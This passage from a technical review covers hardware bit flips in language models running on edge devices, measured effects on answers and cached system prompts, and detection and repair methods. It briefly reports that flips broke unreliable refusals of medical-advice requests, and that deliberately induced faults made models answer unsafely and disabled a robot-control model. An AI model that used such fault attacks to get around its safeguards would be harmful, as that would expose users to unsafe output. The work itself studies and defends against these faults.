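In 240 further runs, half on Qwen3-8B and half on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped one bit and then sent 100 requests. vLLM never removed the damaged block during a run. The share of changed replies stayed about constant throughout, so the total number of changed replies grew steadily. A flip in Qwen's top mantissa bit, for instance, changed about 52% of the replies.

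These results show how far a flip spreads but not how often it makes an answer wrong. Yamamoto and Matsuura measured that in a later study, *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, with flips at 30 random places in the cached prompt. They flipped only the sign bit or the top mantissa bit, because neither had produced gibberish before, and counted only questions that the model answered correctly without a flip. The table gives the results for the top mantissa bit, and those for the sign bit were nearly the same.

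| Task | Answers changed | Changed answers that became wrong | All answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 2.3% | 0.29% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.53% | 59% | 0.31% |

Over all answers, a flip did about as much harm in trivia as in programming, and about 12 times as much in multiple choice as in trivia. In multiple choice, the model could write up to 1,024 tokens. Among changed answers, however, the share that became wrong was much higher for trivia than for the other tasks. A trivia answer is only a few words long, so a flip rarely changes it, but when it does, the new words usually mean something else, whereas a program can change in many ways and still work.

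The scoring also affects these figures. The program that checked the trivia answers rejected some acceptable ones, such as "Tamar River" for "Tamar". After reading the answers, Yamamoto and Matsuura lowered their estimate of the share of changed answers that became wrong from 59% to 47%. In multiple choice, 303 of the 659 wrong answers lacked the closing tag that the prompt required, so a simple format check would catch nearly half of them.

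Flips did nearly all their harm on questions that the model sometimes got wrong anyway. Yamamoto and Matsuura had it answer each question 16 times with random sampling and no flip. In trivia, 11% of the questions received at least one wrong answer, and every answer that a flip later made wrong was to one of these questions. Small rounding differences can also make answers wrong. When vLLM processed the multiple-choice questions in different groups, 1.5% of the answers became wrong without any flip, compared with 3.8% after one.

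The medical claims the model made after a required refusal show the same pattern. The system prompt told the model to decline requests for medical advice, and Yamamoto and Matsuura wrote 100 borderline requests. Such claims appeared with 11 of the 30 flips in the top mantissa bit. The model linked a stiff neck to a pillow or sleeping position, or wrote that redness can be a sign of an infection that needs treatment.

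Eleven of the 30 flips led to harmful replies, but only on 2 of the 100 requests. These flips produced 12 harmful replies among 2,670 combinations of flip and request, or 0.45%. The model also sometimes failed to refuse each of these two requests when it answered with random sampling and no flip. The flips therefore seem to have broken refusals that were already unreliable, and the experiment gives little reason to expect that they would break reliable ones.

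Yamamoto and Matsuura studied attacks on online services, where a single damaged cache block can affect thousands of users. The mechanism would be the same in a home hub that caches a fixed system prompt, and the damaged block might last even longer. On a server, vLLM eventually makes room for new blocks by removing those that haven't been used recently. One large provider reused its system prompts for up to 20 hours. A device with only one system prompt may not need to remove the block before the next restart.

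The number of affected answers would be much smaller. Suppose a flip in the top mantissa bit occurs halfway through a month in which the hub answers 100 requests a day. It would make about five of the remaining 1,500 answers wrong if the requests were all trivia questions, and about 57 if they resembled the multiple-choice test. A random flip can also hit bits that the later study left out, including the top exponent bit, where a flip would usually make the replies unreadable.

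The cached prompt also takes up much less memory than the weights, so fewer flips occur in it. For Qwen3-8B, a cached system prompt of 1,000 tokens takes up about 147 MB. At the assumed ground rate, it would average 0.85 flips in 30 days, compared with about 92 in the BF16 weights. Protecting the cached prompt would therefore remove only about 1% of the flips that can affect every later answer.

A cached system prompt can also give a brief computational fault lasting effects. If the fault occurs while the device is processing the prompt, the wrong keys and values go into the cache, and every later conversation uses them. This is unlikely, because the processing takes only seconds and may happen once a month. Recomputing the prompt for each new conversation would remove the error, but if a weight is wrong, the recomputed cache will be wrong too.

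## Detecting and repairing faults during use

A device that runs for weeks needs to detect and correct wrong weights. Preventing harm, detecting a fault, locating the wrong number and repairing it are separate jobs, and most methods do only one or two. A limit on the size of intermediate results can prevent a wrong answer without revealing the fault. A checksum reveals an error but can't correct it. ECC detects, locates and repairs a single flipped bit every time the chip reads the data.

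How long an error lasts determines when a device can find it. A wrong weight stays wrong until the next reload, so an occasional check is enough. An error in the KV cache lasts only as long as the cache, whose contents differ between conversations, so the device has no reference values in advance to compare them with. A computational fault lasts only a moment, so the device has to check the calculation itself or repeat it.

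### Checking stored data

The simplest check on weights is a checksum, a short number computed from a block of data. When the device loads the model, the software computes and stores a checksum for each block. Later it recomputes each checksum and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the software reloads the block from a trusted copy, usually in flash storage.

Suppose a block of weights contains 7, −3, 12 and 5, and the checksum is their sum, 21. If a bit flip turns 12 into 76, the sum becomes 85. The difference of 64 is the size of the error, but it doesn't identify which weight is wrong. Errors of +64 and −64 in the same block would cancel out. Practical codes such as cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs) also depend on the position of each bit, which prevents most such cancellations. They also detect any single-bit flip.

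This kind of check covers everything in the file, including the scale factors and embeddings that tests of quantized models left out. Most of the work is reading the data. A BF16 model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 GB, so a device that reads 50 GB per second needs 0.12 seconds to read it. Generating a token also requires reading all the weights, so a full check should take about as much time and energy as generating one more.

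A checksum can also protect a cached system prompt, because the cached values don't change once computed. A 1,000-token prompt occupies 147 MB in Qwen3-8B, which would take about 3 milliseconds to check at the same speed. The check would catch bits that flip after the checksum is computed, but not an error made while computing the values.

The device's response to an error matters as much as detecting it. RADAR, an earlier method, stores a signature for each group of weights and suppresses any group that no longer matches, without restoring it. *Rotated Robustness* tested RADAR on four 8-bit models with 3 flips per 10,000 bits, and RADAR failed in all 1,000 trials on each model. With 512 weights per group, about 71% of the groups would contain at least one flip at that rate, and no model could function after losing so many weights. A single flip in a model with billions of weights would suppress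 only 512 of them, so the test is a poor guide to RADAR's performance under rare random faults.

### Checking a multiplication

A different checksum can verify a matrix multiplication while it happens. Engineers call this algorithm-based fault tolerance. Take the linear layer Y = XW, where X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct result Y has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The check works as follows:

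1. Add the rows of X, which gives (4, 6).
2. Multiply that sum by W, which gives (62, 72).
3. Add the rows of Y, which also gives (62, 72).

If a flip turns 43 into 59, the third step gives (78, 72), so the first column contains an error of 16. A second check along the rows locates it. The rows of W add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying X by these sums gives 41 and 93, the row sums Y should have. The rows of the faulty Y add up to 41 and 109, so the error is in the second row, and subtracting 16 restores the 43. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the sums differ slightly. The software has to allow for that, so very small errors go undetected.

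The first check can't detect a weight that was already wrong. If the 7 in W has become 15, steps 2 and 3 both give (110, 72), because both use the wrong weight. The row check can detect the error if the software computed the sums 11 and 15 when it loaded the model and kept them. The expected sums for the rows of Y are then still 41 and 93, but the rows add up to 57 and 125.

The stored row sums also save computation when an edge device decodes for a single user. X then has only one row, so the sum of its rows is that row, and step 2 repeats the whole multiplication, while the row check adds only one column to W.

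Huang and colleagues propose checking only the layers that keep or reduce the length of each token's vector, because errors there do the most harm. In their tests, this prevented between 80.04% and 90.31% of the accuracy loss caused by faults and used about 31% of the arithmetic needed to check every layer. They did not measure how much delay the checks add, and they note that checksums add memory accesses to a process already limited by memory speed.

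*ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds the check into the circuit of an AI accelerator. An added unit compares the checksums and estimates how many errors are large enough to matter. The chip repeats the multiplication only if there are too many. This lets the chip run at a lower voltage and tolerate some timing faults. In one component of a small model, lowering the voltage from 0.9 to 0.72 volts raised perplexity by 18.54 without protection and by 0.29 with it.

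ReaLM used up to 35.83% less energy than earlier protection methods in one component, but only about 3% less in the most sensitive ones. These figures come from circuit synthesis and simulation, not from a finished chip. Xie and colleagues also rely on ECC to handle memory faults and do not cover single-user decoding, which typically runs on a different part of the chip. Most edge devices serve one user at a time, so the design would mainly protect their prefill stage.

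### Limiting extreme values

Most of the damage from random faults comes from numbers that suddenly become enormous, and software can stop these by limiting the range of intermediate results. Earlier methods needed sample data to learn which values were normal, and collecting the limits took up to 217.5 hours on an A100 GPU. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FT2*, take the limits from the answer itself:

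1. Before use, the software selects the layers whose output reaches another linear layer without first passing through a scaling step or an activation function, either of which would shrink a huge value.
2. While the model produces the first token, the software records the smallest and largest output of each selected layer.
3. It doubles these limits. Without this margin, the method clipped so many normal values that wrong answers became more common than with no protection.
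4. For every later token, it moves any value outside the limits to the nearest limit and replaces "not a number" with zero.

If the largest value during the first token is 6, FT2 sets the limit at 12. If a flip then turns 0.5 into 32,768, FT2 reduces the value to 12, which is still wrong but much less harmful. Across seven models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion weights, FT2 reduced silent data corruption (SDC) by an average of 92.92%. The highest SDC rate without protection was 9.79%, when every flip hit an exponent bit, and FT2 reduced it to 0.27%.

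FT2 has no limits to apply until the first token is complete. Sun, Zhu and colleagues consider this gap in protection negligible, because the first token takes less than 9% of the running time and is often an unimportant word such as "the". That is reasonable for their tests, where the models wrote 60 or 180 tokens. But a device that replies with a single label, as in a multiple-choice test, would get almost no protection from FT2.

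The method also assumes that ECC protects the weights. If a weight is already wrong when the software records the limits, the distorted values count as normal.

*Rotated Robustness* reduces the damage from wrong weights instead. A flip does the most harm when the wrong weight multiplies an unusually large input, so the method spreads large inputs over many features. With two features, it turns the inputs (a, 0) into (a/√2, a/√2). A matching change to the weights keeps the layer's result the same, apart from rounding. With 3 flips per 10,000 bits, the unprotected 8-bit Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of trials, and the protected version failed in none of 1,000. At the assumed ground rate, a device would take about 34,000 years to collect that many flips. A similar rotation designed for quantization did equally well in this test, so some quantized models may already have much of this protection.

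Some protections can lower overall accuracy. Huang and colleagues ran the most sensitive layers of Phi-3.5-mini in 8-bit integers, which limit the damage from a bit flip. On ARC, accuracy with a fault in the first-token stage rose from 81.76% to 83.01%, but accuracy without a fault fell from 85.20% to 84.39%. The change would therefore raise overall accuracy only if more than about 39% of answers had such a fault. The threshold on BoolQ is about 31%, and both are far above any plausible fault rate.

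FlipGuard, by Chen and colleagues, protects the exponent bits and fine-tunes the model to correct errors. It reduced the damage from bit flips in two small models, BERT and GPT-2.

### Test prompts and repeated tokens

A device can also test itself by running the model on a fixed prompt. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) first runs the prompt through the undamaged model and stores the last layer's output. Later, the device runs the same prompt, generates one token and compares the last layer's output with the stored reference. Any difference means that something has changed, even if the token is the same.

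Researchers injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models with 1 to 30 billion weights. A 200-token test prompt detected 91.1% to 99.8% of the flips, with an average of 94.7%, and checking after every answer added 1.0% to 7.7% to the running time. A one-token prompt detected only 8% to 48%. Most of the missed flips were in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

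Karamat and colleagues object that a single fixed prompt may leave some weights unused. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the prompt can't test an expert that the router never picks for it. Testing more often doesn't help, because a prompt that misses a bit flip once will miss it every time.

Tahmasivand and colleagues write that LM-Fix can also handle faults in caches and arithmetic, but this holds only if the error is still present when LM-Fix runs its test prompt. An arithmetic fault that occurs while the model is answering a user is over by then. The test prompt also has its own KV cache, so the test doesn't detect a bit flip in the cache for the user's conversation.

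Huang and colleagues generate the first token twice to catch computational faults. After prefill, the model processes the last prompt token again, using the same KV cache. If the two tokens differ, the software discards the attempt and starts again. This check caught 82.20% of the faults that would have reduced accuracy, and it lengthened the wait for the first token by 3.37%. Most of the missed faults had corrupted the KV cache during prefill, so both passes read the same wrong values. A wrong weight would also affect both passes.

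Repeating the whole answer has the same weakness and doubles the work. A third run allows a majority vote but triples the work. If all three runs use the same corrupted weight, they can all produce the same wrong answer.

### Locating and repairing the damage

Once a test detects a wrong weight, the simplest repair is to reload the model. LM-Fix avoids this by repairing only the damaged weights. It first clears the processor's cache and repeats the test. If the error remains, it compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the faulty layer. It then searches for the columns of the weight matrix that give wrong results, rotates the matrix by 90 degrees and repeats the search to find the rows.

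The wrong weights must lie where those rows and columns cross. If an input of 3 multiplies one wrong weight and the result is 12 too high, the weight is 4 too high. With several wrong weights, the software solves a set of such equations. It treats the stored bits as integers, which avoids rounding errors and restores every bit exactly. LM-Fix can repair up to 50 weights per layer and is more than 100 times as fast as a full reload. However, the reference data takes 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, or 114 to 300 MB for a 6 GB model.

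BitFlipScope, by Karamat and colleagues, locates faults with or without a clean copy of the model. With a copy, it runs both models on the same inputs and compares their intermediate results block by block to find the damaged block, where the results diverge sharply. It then finds the damaged layer, uses hashes (digital fingerprints of the data) to identify the damaged matrix, and compares only that matrix's weights one by one. Replacing the damaged matrix restored full accuracy in every test.

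When no clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope makes each block's contribution slightly larger or smaller and measures the loss on questions with known answers. The loss changes little if the block is healthy, but if the block is damaged, the loss falls when the contribution shrinks and rises when the contribution grows. BitFlipScope then removes the damaged block's contribution. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on MMLU from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the bit flip, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 3.9% to 56%, compared with 69%.

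Those flips were chosen to be disastrous, so they were easy to detect, but a flip that causes only a few wrong answers might not be. Losing 10 to 13 points of accuracy is also hard to justify if the device has an intact copy of the model in flash, since reloading it would remove the fault completely. Karamat and colleagues reply that stored copies can themselves be damaged or hard to reach, which is more plausible for a satellite than for a phone.

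### How many wrong answers come between checks?

The checking interval limits how many answers a device gives with a corrupted weight. Suppose a home hub answers 100 requests a day and checks its weights once a day, and each check finds and repairs every harmful bit flip. A harmful flip can then affect at most 100 answers, and about 50 on average.

The previous example of a BF16 model with 3 billion weights had about 0.072 harmful flips a day at the assumed ground rate and 1.5 in low orbit. If every answer after a harmful flip is wrong until the next check, the expected share of wrong answers is

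1 − (1 − exp(−rC)) / (rC)

where r is the number of harmful flips per day and C is the interval in days. The table gives the expected number of wrong answers out of 3,000 in 30 days.

| Interval between checks | Ground, assumed rate | Low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| No check for 30 days | 1,771 | 2,933 |
| One day | 105 | 1,446 |
| One hour | 4.5 | 92 |
| Ten minutes | 0.7 | 16 |

An hourly checksum would take 0.12 seconds, or 0.003% of each hour, and prevent more than 99% of wrong answers for a device on the ground. Checking more often helps little unless the check also catches nearly every harmful flip. If a test prompt misses 1% of harmful flips and the device repairs only the corrupted weights it detects, the missed flips would cause about 32 wrong answers a month.

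A check can't undo the effects of an answer the user has already read or an action a robot has already taken. LM-Fix can avoid this by holding each answer until the test has passed, but then the user can't read the answer as the model writes it. With periodic checks, a device could at least record its answers since the last successful check and mark them as doubtful when a check fails.

### Are these methods ready for edge devices?

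SAVE is the only system tested here that ran on an edge chip, NVIDIA's Orin. Zheng and colleagues describe a few megabytes of Orin's memory as free of bit flips. SAVE first works out which bits matter. For example, if an intermediate result must lie between 0.15 and 0.26, the first eight bits of its 32-bit form are always the same, so a simple range check catches a flip in any of them. SAVE uses the protected memory for the values that are hardest to check. The weights stay in ordinary memory, and after each layer the CPU compares them with a second copy. If it finds an error, the calculation restarts from that layer.

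Models protected by SAVE kept their accuracy under 4,096 simulated bit flips, while three consecutive flips reduced the accuracy of unprotected models to below 5%. Zheng and colleagues tested vision and robot-control models and left language models to future work, partly because SAVE would have to protect the KV cache. They also argue that chat users can easily spot an irrelevant response. That argument doesn't cover fluent wrong answers, or a home hub that carries out a command before anyone reads it.

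The low overhead may not carry over either. On Orin, the CPU and GPU share memory. Normal decoding reads the weights once per token, and SAVE would also have to reread them and read the second copy. Because memory speed limits decoding, each token could take up to three times as long.

| Method | Faults it addresses | Extra time | Extra memory or chip area | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompt (Tahmasivand and colleagues) | Weights | 1.0–7.7% | Under 1 KB, plus 1.9–5% of the model for repair | A100 server |
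| Repeated first token (Huang and colleagues) | Calculations up to the first token | 3.37% longer wait for the first token | Not measured | A100 server |
| Range limits (Sun, Zhu and colleagues) | Calculations after the first token | 3.42% on average, 8.91% at worst | At most 512 bytes | A100 and H100 servers |
| Checksum circuit (Xie and colleagues) | Calculations | Only when it repeats a multiplication | 1.42% of the area, with 1.79% more power | Simulated circuit |
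| *Rotated Robustness* | 8-bit weights in linear layers | 5.2–14.1% in prefill, 0.5–9.8% in decoding | 0.097–0.584% of the weights | H200 server |
| Fault localization (Karamat and colleagues) | Weights, after a failure | Extra runs for diagnosis | A clean copy for full repair | RTX 6000 Ada workstation GPU |
| SAVE (Zheng and colleagues) | Weights and intermediate results | 8% on average, 10–15% in lower precision | A second copy of the weights, with 20% more CPU use | Orin and larger GPUs |

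Tahmasivand and colleagues recommend LM-Fix for edge devices because it needs little memory and avoids reloading a model over a poor connection. Its relative overhead depends heavily on answer length, and their percentages are for answers of up to 200 tokens. For a model with 3 billion weights, a 200-token test prompt takes about 1.2 trillion arithmetic operations, or 0.6 seconds on a chip that performs 2 trillion a second. If each token of an answer takes 0.12 seconds, the test adds 2.5% to the time for a 200-token answer but 50% for a 10-token command such as dimming a lamp. A device that mostly handles short commands would do better to test periodically.

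None of the language-model methods has been shown to work for weeks at a time on an edge device, and none covers weights, cached values and calculations all at once. Combining three checks could cover most of the gaps. An hourly checksum would protect the weights, a check before each conversation would protect the cached system prompt, and stored row sums would protect the multiplications. The first two should add little overhead, but the delay from the third is unknown.

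### Hardware or software?

One objection to software checks is that the hardware should handle these faults. ECC corrects single bit flips as the chip reads the data, so they don't cause wrong answers between checks. It also covers the KV cache, which a test prompt can't. With working ECC, a periodic check of the weights would find almost no faults.

Defenders of software protection reply that many devices don't have ECC. Chen and colleagues say resource-constrained and outdated hardware often lacks it. The developer of a phone app can't add ECC to the phone but can add a checksum. Defenders also reply that ECC doesn't cover calculations. Google's chip made silent errors in the proton beam even though its main memory had ECC.

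Both replies are correct, but the software a device needs depends on whether it has ECC. Without ECC, the largest risk is faults in the weights, so the device mainly needs checks on those, and FT2 or a repeated first token would miss such faults. A device with ECC mainly needs checks on its calculations, though the benefit may be small. Google's chip would have an estimated nine or so silent errors a year in low orbit. If each error ruined one answer and FT2 worked as well as in its own tests, it would slow every answer by about 3% to prevent about eight bad answers a year. That could be worthwhile for a satellite that acts on its model's output, but hardly for a home assistant, which would have far fewer errors on the ground.

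Tahmasivand and colleagues add that ECC can't correct every memory fault, and they cite a field study in which multi-bit errors were becoming more common. When SECDED detects a double flip, software could reload the damaged block of weights and generate the answer again instead of letting the program stop.

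## Is there a research gap, and why did it arise?

Many papers on bit flips in language models begin by saying that hardly anyone has studied the subject. Written out as an argument, the claim of a research gap has four premises and a conclusion:

- Robustness research on language models studies changes to the input.
- Quantization research studies rounding errors.
- Research on hardware faults has studied image classifiers and data centres.
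- Instruction-tuned models now run on devices with less protection against faults.
- Researchers therefore know little about how these models behave when a fault occurs.

This was a fair description in 2023, but since 2025 several fault studies have tested language models, many of them instruction-tuned. The remaining gap is much narrower than argued.

### How surveys of robustness treat hardware faults

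Research on hostile inputs is a large field. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the literature on attacks against language models, counts jailbreaks in 712 papers and prompt injection in 192. Because the audit covers only attacks, it can't show how many papers deal with accidental faults.

Surveys of robustness are better evidence because they define what the field covers. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines robustness as stable predictions under "specific perturbations or variations in the input data". A bit flip in a model's weights falls outside this definition because it leaves the user's prompt unchanged. The survey by Xu and colleagues, which also has "robustness" in its title, deals with jailbreaks.

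Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in Cloud*, reviewed nine earlier surveys and found the same division. Surveys of trustworthiness discussed hostile prompts and guardrails but largely ignored the machines that run the model. Noor and colleagues do cover silent data corruption (SDC), which they call "an unavoidable operational reality" in large clusters, but they consider only cloud data centres, not phones or robots.

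At least one review, by Das and colleagues, covers both accidental and deliberate bit flips, and includes both language models and edge accelerators. It therefore deals with hardware faults in language models on edge devices, but it also covers image networks and several other kinds of model, and its abstract doesn't mention instruction tuning.

Differences in vocabulary probably add to the division. Most fault researchers write about "resilience", "vulnerability" or "error propagation", so a search for "robustness" would miss many of the experiments described in earlier sections.

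### Do the other premises hold?

The premise about quantization holds for quantization researchers. Bacellar and colleagues point out that a study linking fewer bits to weaker safety tested the models with prompts and left their memory intact. *GoldenTransformer* (2025), which presents a fault-injection toolkit, describes work on quantization errors as "disjoint" from general research on fault injection. But several fault researchers have started to close this gap by flipping bits in integer weights, though they have rarely done so in the scale factors.

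Research on hardware faults used to focus on image classifiers, but it now covers language models too. According to *GoldenTransformer*, the established injection tools mostly served image networks and other simple architectures. *RangeGuard* (2026), which proposes an error-correction method, says that reliability analysis for language models "has only recently emerged". *LLM-PRISM* compares four earlier fault studies of language models, three of which used transient faults, and argues that researchers have neglected permanent faults.

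Good evidence shows that instruction-tuned models now run on small devices. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) reports energy measurements for 4-bit versions of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and a related vision-language model on a Raspberry Pi 5 and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, both small boards with 8 GB of memory. Language models have also reached orbit. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (2026) mentions a 4-bit model that ran on an edge computer in space and a satellite that ran Google's Gemma on an H100, a data-centre GPU.

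Whether these devices have less protection depends on the hardware. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) reports that commercial hardware in small satellites typically has no error-correcting code (ECC) for its memory. An H100 has ECC, so a model in orbit isn't necessarily on an unprotected chip. However, according to the same paper, a particle can flip a cluster of neighbouring bits in the stacked memory of such GPUs, which ECC may be unable to correct.

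### What the fault studies cover

The table lists the main studies of random faults in language models from 2023 to 2026. "Tuned" means instruction-tuned, and "length of operation" is the longest time a fault stayed in place.

| Study | Model | Location of faults | Number format | Hardware | Length of operation | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Small early models | Calculations | Floating point | CPU | One input | Changed output |
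| Sun and colleagues | Tuned | Calculations and weights | Floating point, 8-bit and 4-bit integers | Server GPUs | One answer | Accuracy and text quality |
| Xia and Zhang | Base | KV cache | 16-bit cache, 8-bit weights | Simulated edge chip | One test input | Perplexity and accuracy |
| Huang and colleagues | Two tuned, one base | Calculations, weights and KV cache | Mostly floating point | Server GPU | One answer | Accuracy |
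| Chai and colleagues | Apparently both | GPU registers | 32-bit registers | Server GPU | One run | Crashes, changed tokens and task scores |
| *Rotated Robustness* | Apparently base | Weights | 8-bit integers | Server GPU | One test | Perplexity |
| Wen and colleagues | Base and tuned | Weights | Floating point | Server GPUs | One test | Problems solved and type of failure |
| Rubey and colleagues | Tuned | Weights | Not given in the main text | Not given in the main text | One agent task | Tasks completed, tokens used and harmful actions |
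| Yamamoto and Matsuura | Tuned | Cached system prompt | BF16 | Small desktop computer | 100 requests | Correct answers that became wrong |

None of these studies combines an instruction-tuned language model, random faults and a real edge device, and none ran for days or weeks. Yamamoto and Matsuura used the closest hardware, an NVIDIA DGX Spark desktop machine, but they used it to imitate a shared server.

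The lack of tests on edge hardware matters less for memory faults than for other faults. If the top exponent bit of a stored weight flips, the weight takes the same wrong value on a phone as on a server, and later calculations are nearly the same, so server results should apply well to phones. Crashes and computational faults depend much more on the chip and its software, so a result from an A100 may not apply to a phone.

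The lack of experiments lasting weeks is also less serious than it looks, because researchers can calculate the risk over a month from the effect of single bit flips. But they need the device's actual flip rate to do so, which injection experiments can't measure.

Two other missing combinations are harder to work around:

- A 4-bit instruction-tuned model that writes its own answers while random faults occur. Edge devices often use such models, but Sun and colleagues tested their quantized models only on multiple-choice questions.
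- Base and tuned versions of one model with identical faults, scored on refusals, tool calls and stopping as well as on correct answers. Wen and colleagues compared base and tuned versions only on programming.

Simulations for edge chips don't fill these gaps either. *SHIELD* (2026) proposes a memory design for such chips and tests the effect of random errors in BF16 intermediate results. Perplexity worsened quickly once more than about one bit in a million was wrong. The mantissa bits of the KV cache tolerated up to one wrong bit in 10,000, still only a tenth of the limit Xia and Zhang found for all the bits of their cache. But perplexity doesn't show whether a model still follows instructions.

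Attack experiments come closer to real devices. *FATCAT* (2026) describes tests in which electromagnetic pulses disturbed a Jetson Orin Nano while it controlled a robot arm. In other tests, deliberately induced transient faults led language models to give unsafe answers to as many as 97% of prompts, with the stored weights intact. Physical fault tests have therefore covered both instruction-tuned models and edge boards. There is also reliability research on robots, including *CREATE* (2026), a study of AI systems that act in the physical world. But because an attacker aims for a harmful result, *FATCAT* does not estimate how often accidental faults would make a model answer a prompt it would otherwise refuse.

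### Reasons that researchers give

Researchers document some causes of the gap when they explain why they left certain faults out. The clearest cause is the assumption that ECC is enough protection. For this reason, both Xie and colleagues and Sun, Zhu and colleagues left out memory faults, and Sun and colleagues left out single flips in weights.

Assuming that ECC protects the weights is reasonable for a server GPU, but on a device without ECC, single bit flips in weights are the main risk. The assumption has influenced research, although Huang et al. and Wen et al. did inject such faults.

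The computing time needed for fault injection is another documented cause of the gap. Sun and colleagues say that testing every possible fault is infeasible. Their 13 million runs took about 4,800 GPU-hours, or 1.3 seconds each. At that speed, flipping every bit of a BF16 model with 8 billion weights once, on a single prompt, would take about 5,400 GPU-years. Wen and colleagues add that most earlier tools couldn't inject errors into such large models in a reasonable time. Their tool reads the stored floating-point numbers as integers, which makes injection more than 1,000 times as fast.

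However, computing time is a poor explanation for the lack of matched tests of base and tuned models. The earlier estimate was about 4,500 runs per version, even without reusing the same flips for both. At 1.3 seconds per run, testing both versions would take a little over three GPU-hours. Even if written answers took ten times as long, a single GPU could finish in a day and a half.

Researchers have documented that open-ended text is hard to score, but the claim that this helped cause the research gap is an inference. Chai and colleagues note that image networks usually have a specific accuracy measure, while language models need several more complex ones. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's test of refusals, the 100 medical requests had no reference answers, so one of the two researchers checked every medical claim by hand. Multiple-choice tests do not need this checking, which may be why researchers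 so often choose them.

### Causes inferred from the pattern of research

The separation of research communities is documented, but nobody has shown that it caused the neglect. Sun et al. and Huang et al. presented at supercomputing conferences, and Agarwal et al. at a software reliability conference. Huang et al. explain why the subject matters with examples from scientific computing, such as a model that predicts extreme weather. Researchers with that background have little reason to ask whether a home assistant still refuses a request after a hardware fault. There are exceptions, such as Chen et al., who published at a language processing conference.

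Companies that train large models have their own reason to study hardware faults, which may have drawn attention away from small devices. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Google's estimate of one silent data corruption (SDC) event every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to SDC. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, explain that one corrupted result can affect the whole model because thousands of chips combine their results at each training step.

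Ma and colleagues had access to 15 machines that a cloud provider had removed from service for producing silent errors. They trained models on these machines and on healthy ones in parallel. Models fine-tuned on most of the faulty machines performed about as well as those fine-tuned on healthy ones, but on some machines the training loss jumped, and in some cases the weights were ruined. If a less obvious error remained after instruction tuning, the developer would ship it to every device.

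Still, the evidence that research on training displaced research on inference is weak. Ma and colleagues complained in 2025 that most studies of SDC in AI models dealt with inference and few with training. The errors companies find in training also come mostly from defective chips, which require different experiments than transient faults do.

A more convincing explanation, though also an inference, is that deliberate attacks have drawn researchers' attention away from random faults. *Rotated Robustness* notes that most research on bit-flip attacks has concentrated on flips that an attacker selects. In such work, random flips often serve only as a control. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that three chosen flips in a robot-control model with 8-bit weights reduced its success rate in simulation from 88% to 0%, while 300 random flips did no harm.

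Research on attacks can still produce useful data on random faults. *Rotated Robustness* reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small 8-bit model. Each trial randomly flipped 3 of every 10,000 bits in the model's linear layers, or about 200,000 bits. Perplexity rose above 100, the paper's threshold for catastrophic failure, in only 26 trials, but it reached 6,442 in the worst one.

Another plausible cause is that few faults are reported from devices. A data-centre operator can repeat a calculation on a healthy machine and compare the results, as Ma and colleagues did, but the owner of a home hub sees one strange answer, which could be an ordinary mistake, and has no second machine to check it against. Public reports like Google's and Meta's don't seem to exist for language models on phones or home hubs, so researchers have little evidence that the problem is worth studying.

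### Objections to the gap claim

Researchers have tested instruction-tuned models under hardware faults, but they have barely tested the effect of instruction tuning itself. Five of the nine studies in the table definitely include instruction-tuned models, and all five date from 2025 or 2026.

Several papers also claim to be the first of their kind. Chai and colleagues claim the first study of language models that injects faults into GPU instructions, and Huang and colleagues claim the first detailed model of how errors spread during inference. Rubey and colleagues claim the first systematic study of agents, and *GoldenTransformer* claims the first open-source injection toolkit made specifically for transformers. These claims can all be true because each concerns a different part of the subject, but together they suggest that the subject as a whole is less neglected than each paper implies.

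Wen and colleagues claim to be the first to report that soft errors can trigger hallucinations, which they define as output that conflicts with the prompt or with facts about the world. This claim is harder to accept, because Sun and colleagues had described fluent answers with wrong information a year earlier, although hallucination was not their subject. Wen and colleagues' sorting of the failures into four types is more clearly new.

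The most serious objection is that transient faults may be too rare to matter. Altenbernd and colleagues call SDC from such faults "comparatively rare" at ground level. Meta's figures also suggest this: 16,000 GPUs had six interruptions attributed to SDC in 54 days, or one for about every 400 years of GPU operation, and that count includes interruptions caused by defective chips. The true error rate must be higher, since many silent errors never interrupt anything, and the GPUs had ECC. But a single well-protected device would probably run for many years without a noticeable fault.

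For devices without ECC, the answer depends on the flip rate. At the lower of the two ground rates, if home hubs running a BF16 model with 3 billion weights went 30 days without a restart, harmful flips would ruin about 1% of all their answers. Small models already get a far larger share wrong on difficult tests. However, the ruined answers would all come from about 2% of the hubs, each of which would keep failing until its next restart.

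The rarity of bit flips therefore makes the gap matter less in practice, most of all for phones and other devices that people restart often or that have ECC. This argument is weaker for satellites and for unattended machines that act on a model's output. Without measured flip rates for these systems, we cannot say whether the risk is negligible.

### What laws and safety standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur in the system or its environment. It lists technical redundancy, such as backup plans or a fail-safe mode, as one way to achieve this. A separate paragraph covers attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail, so under the Act good results on hostile inputs don't replace protection against faults.

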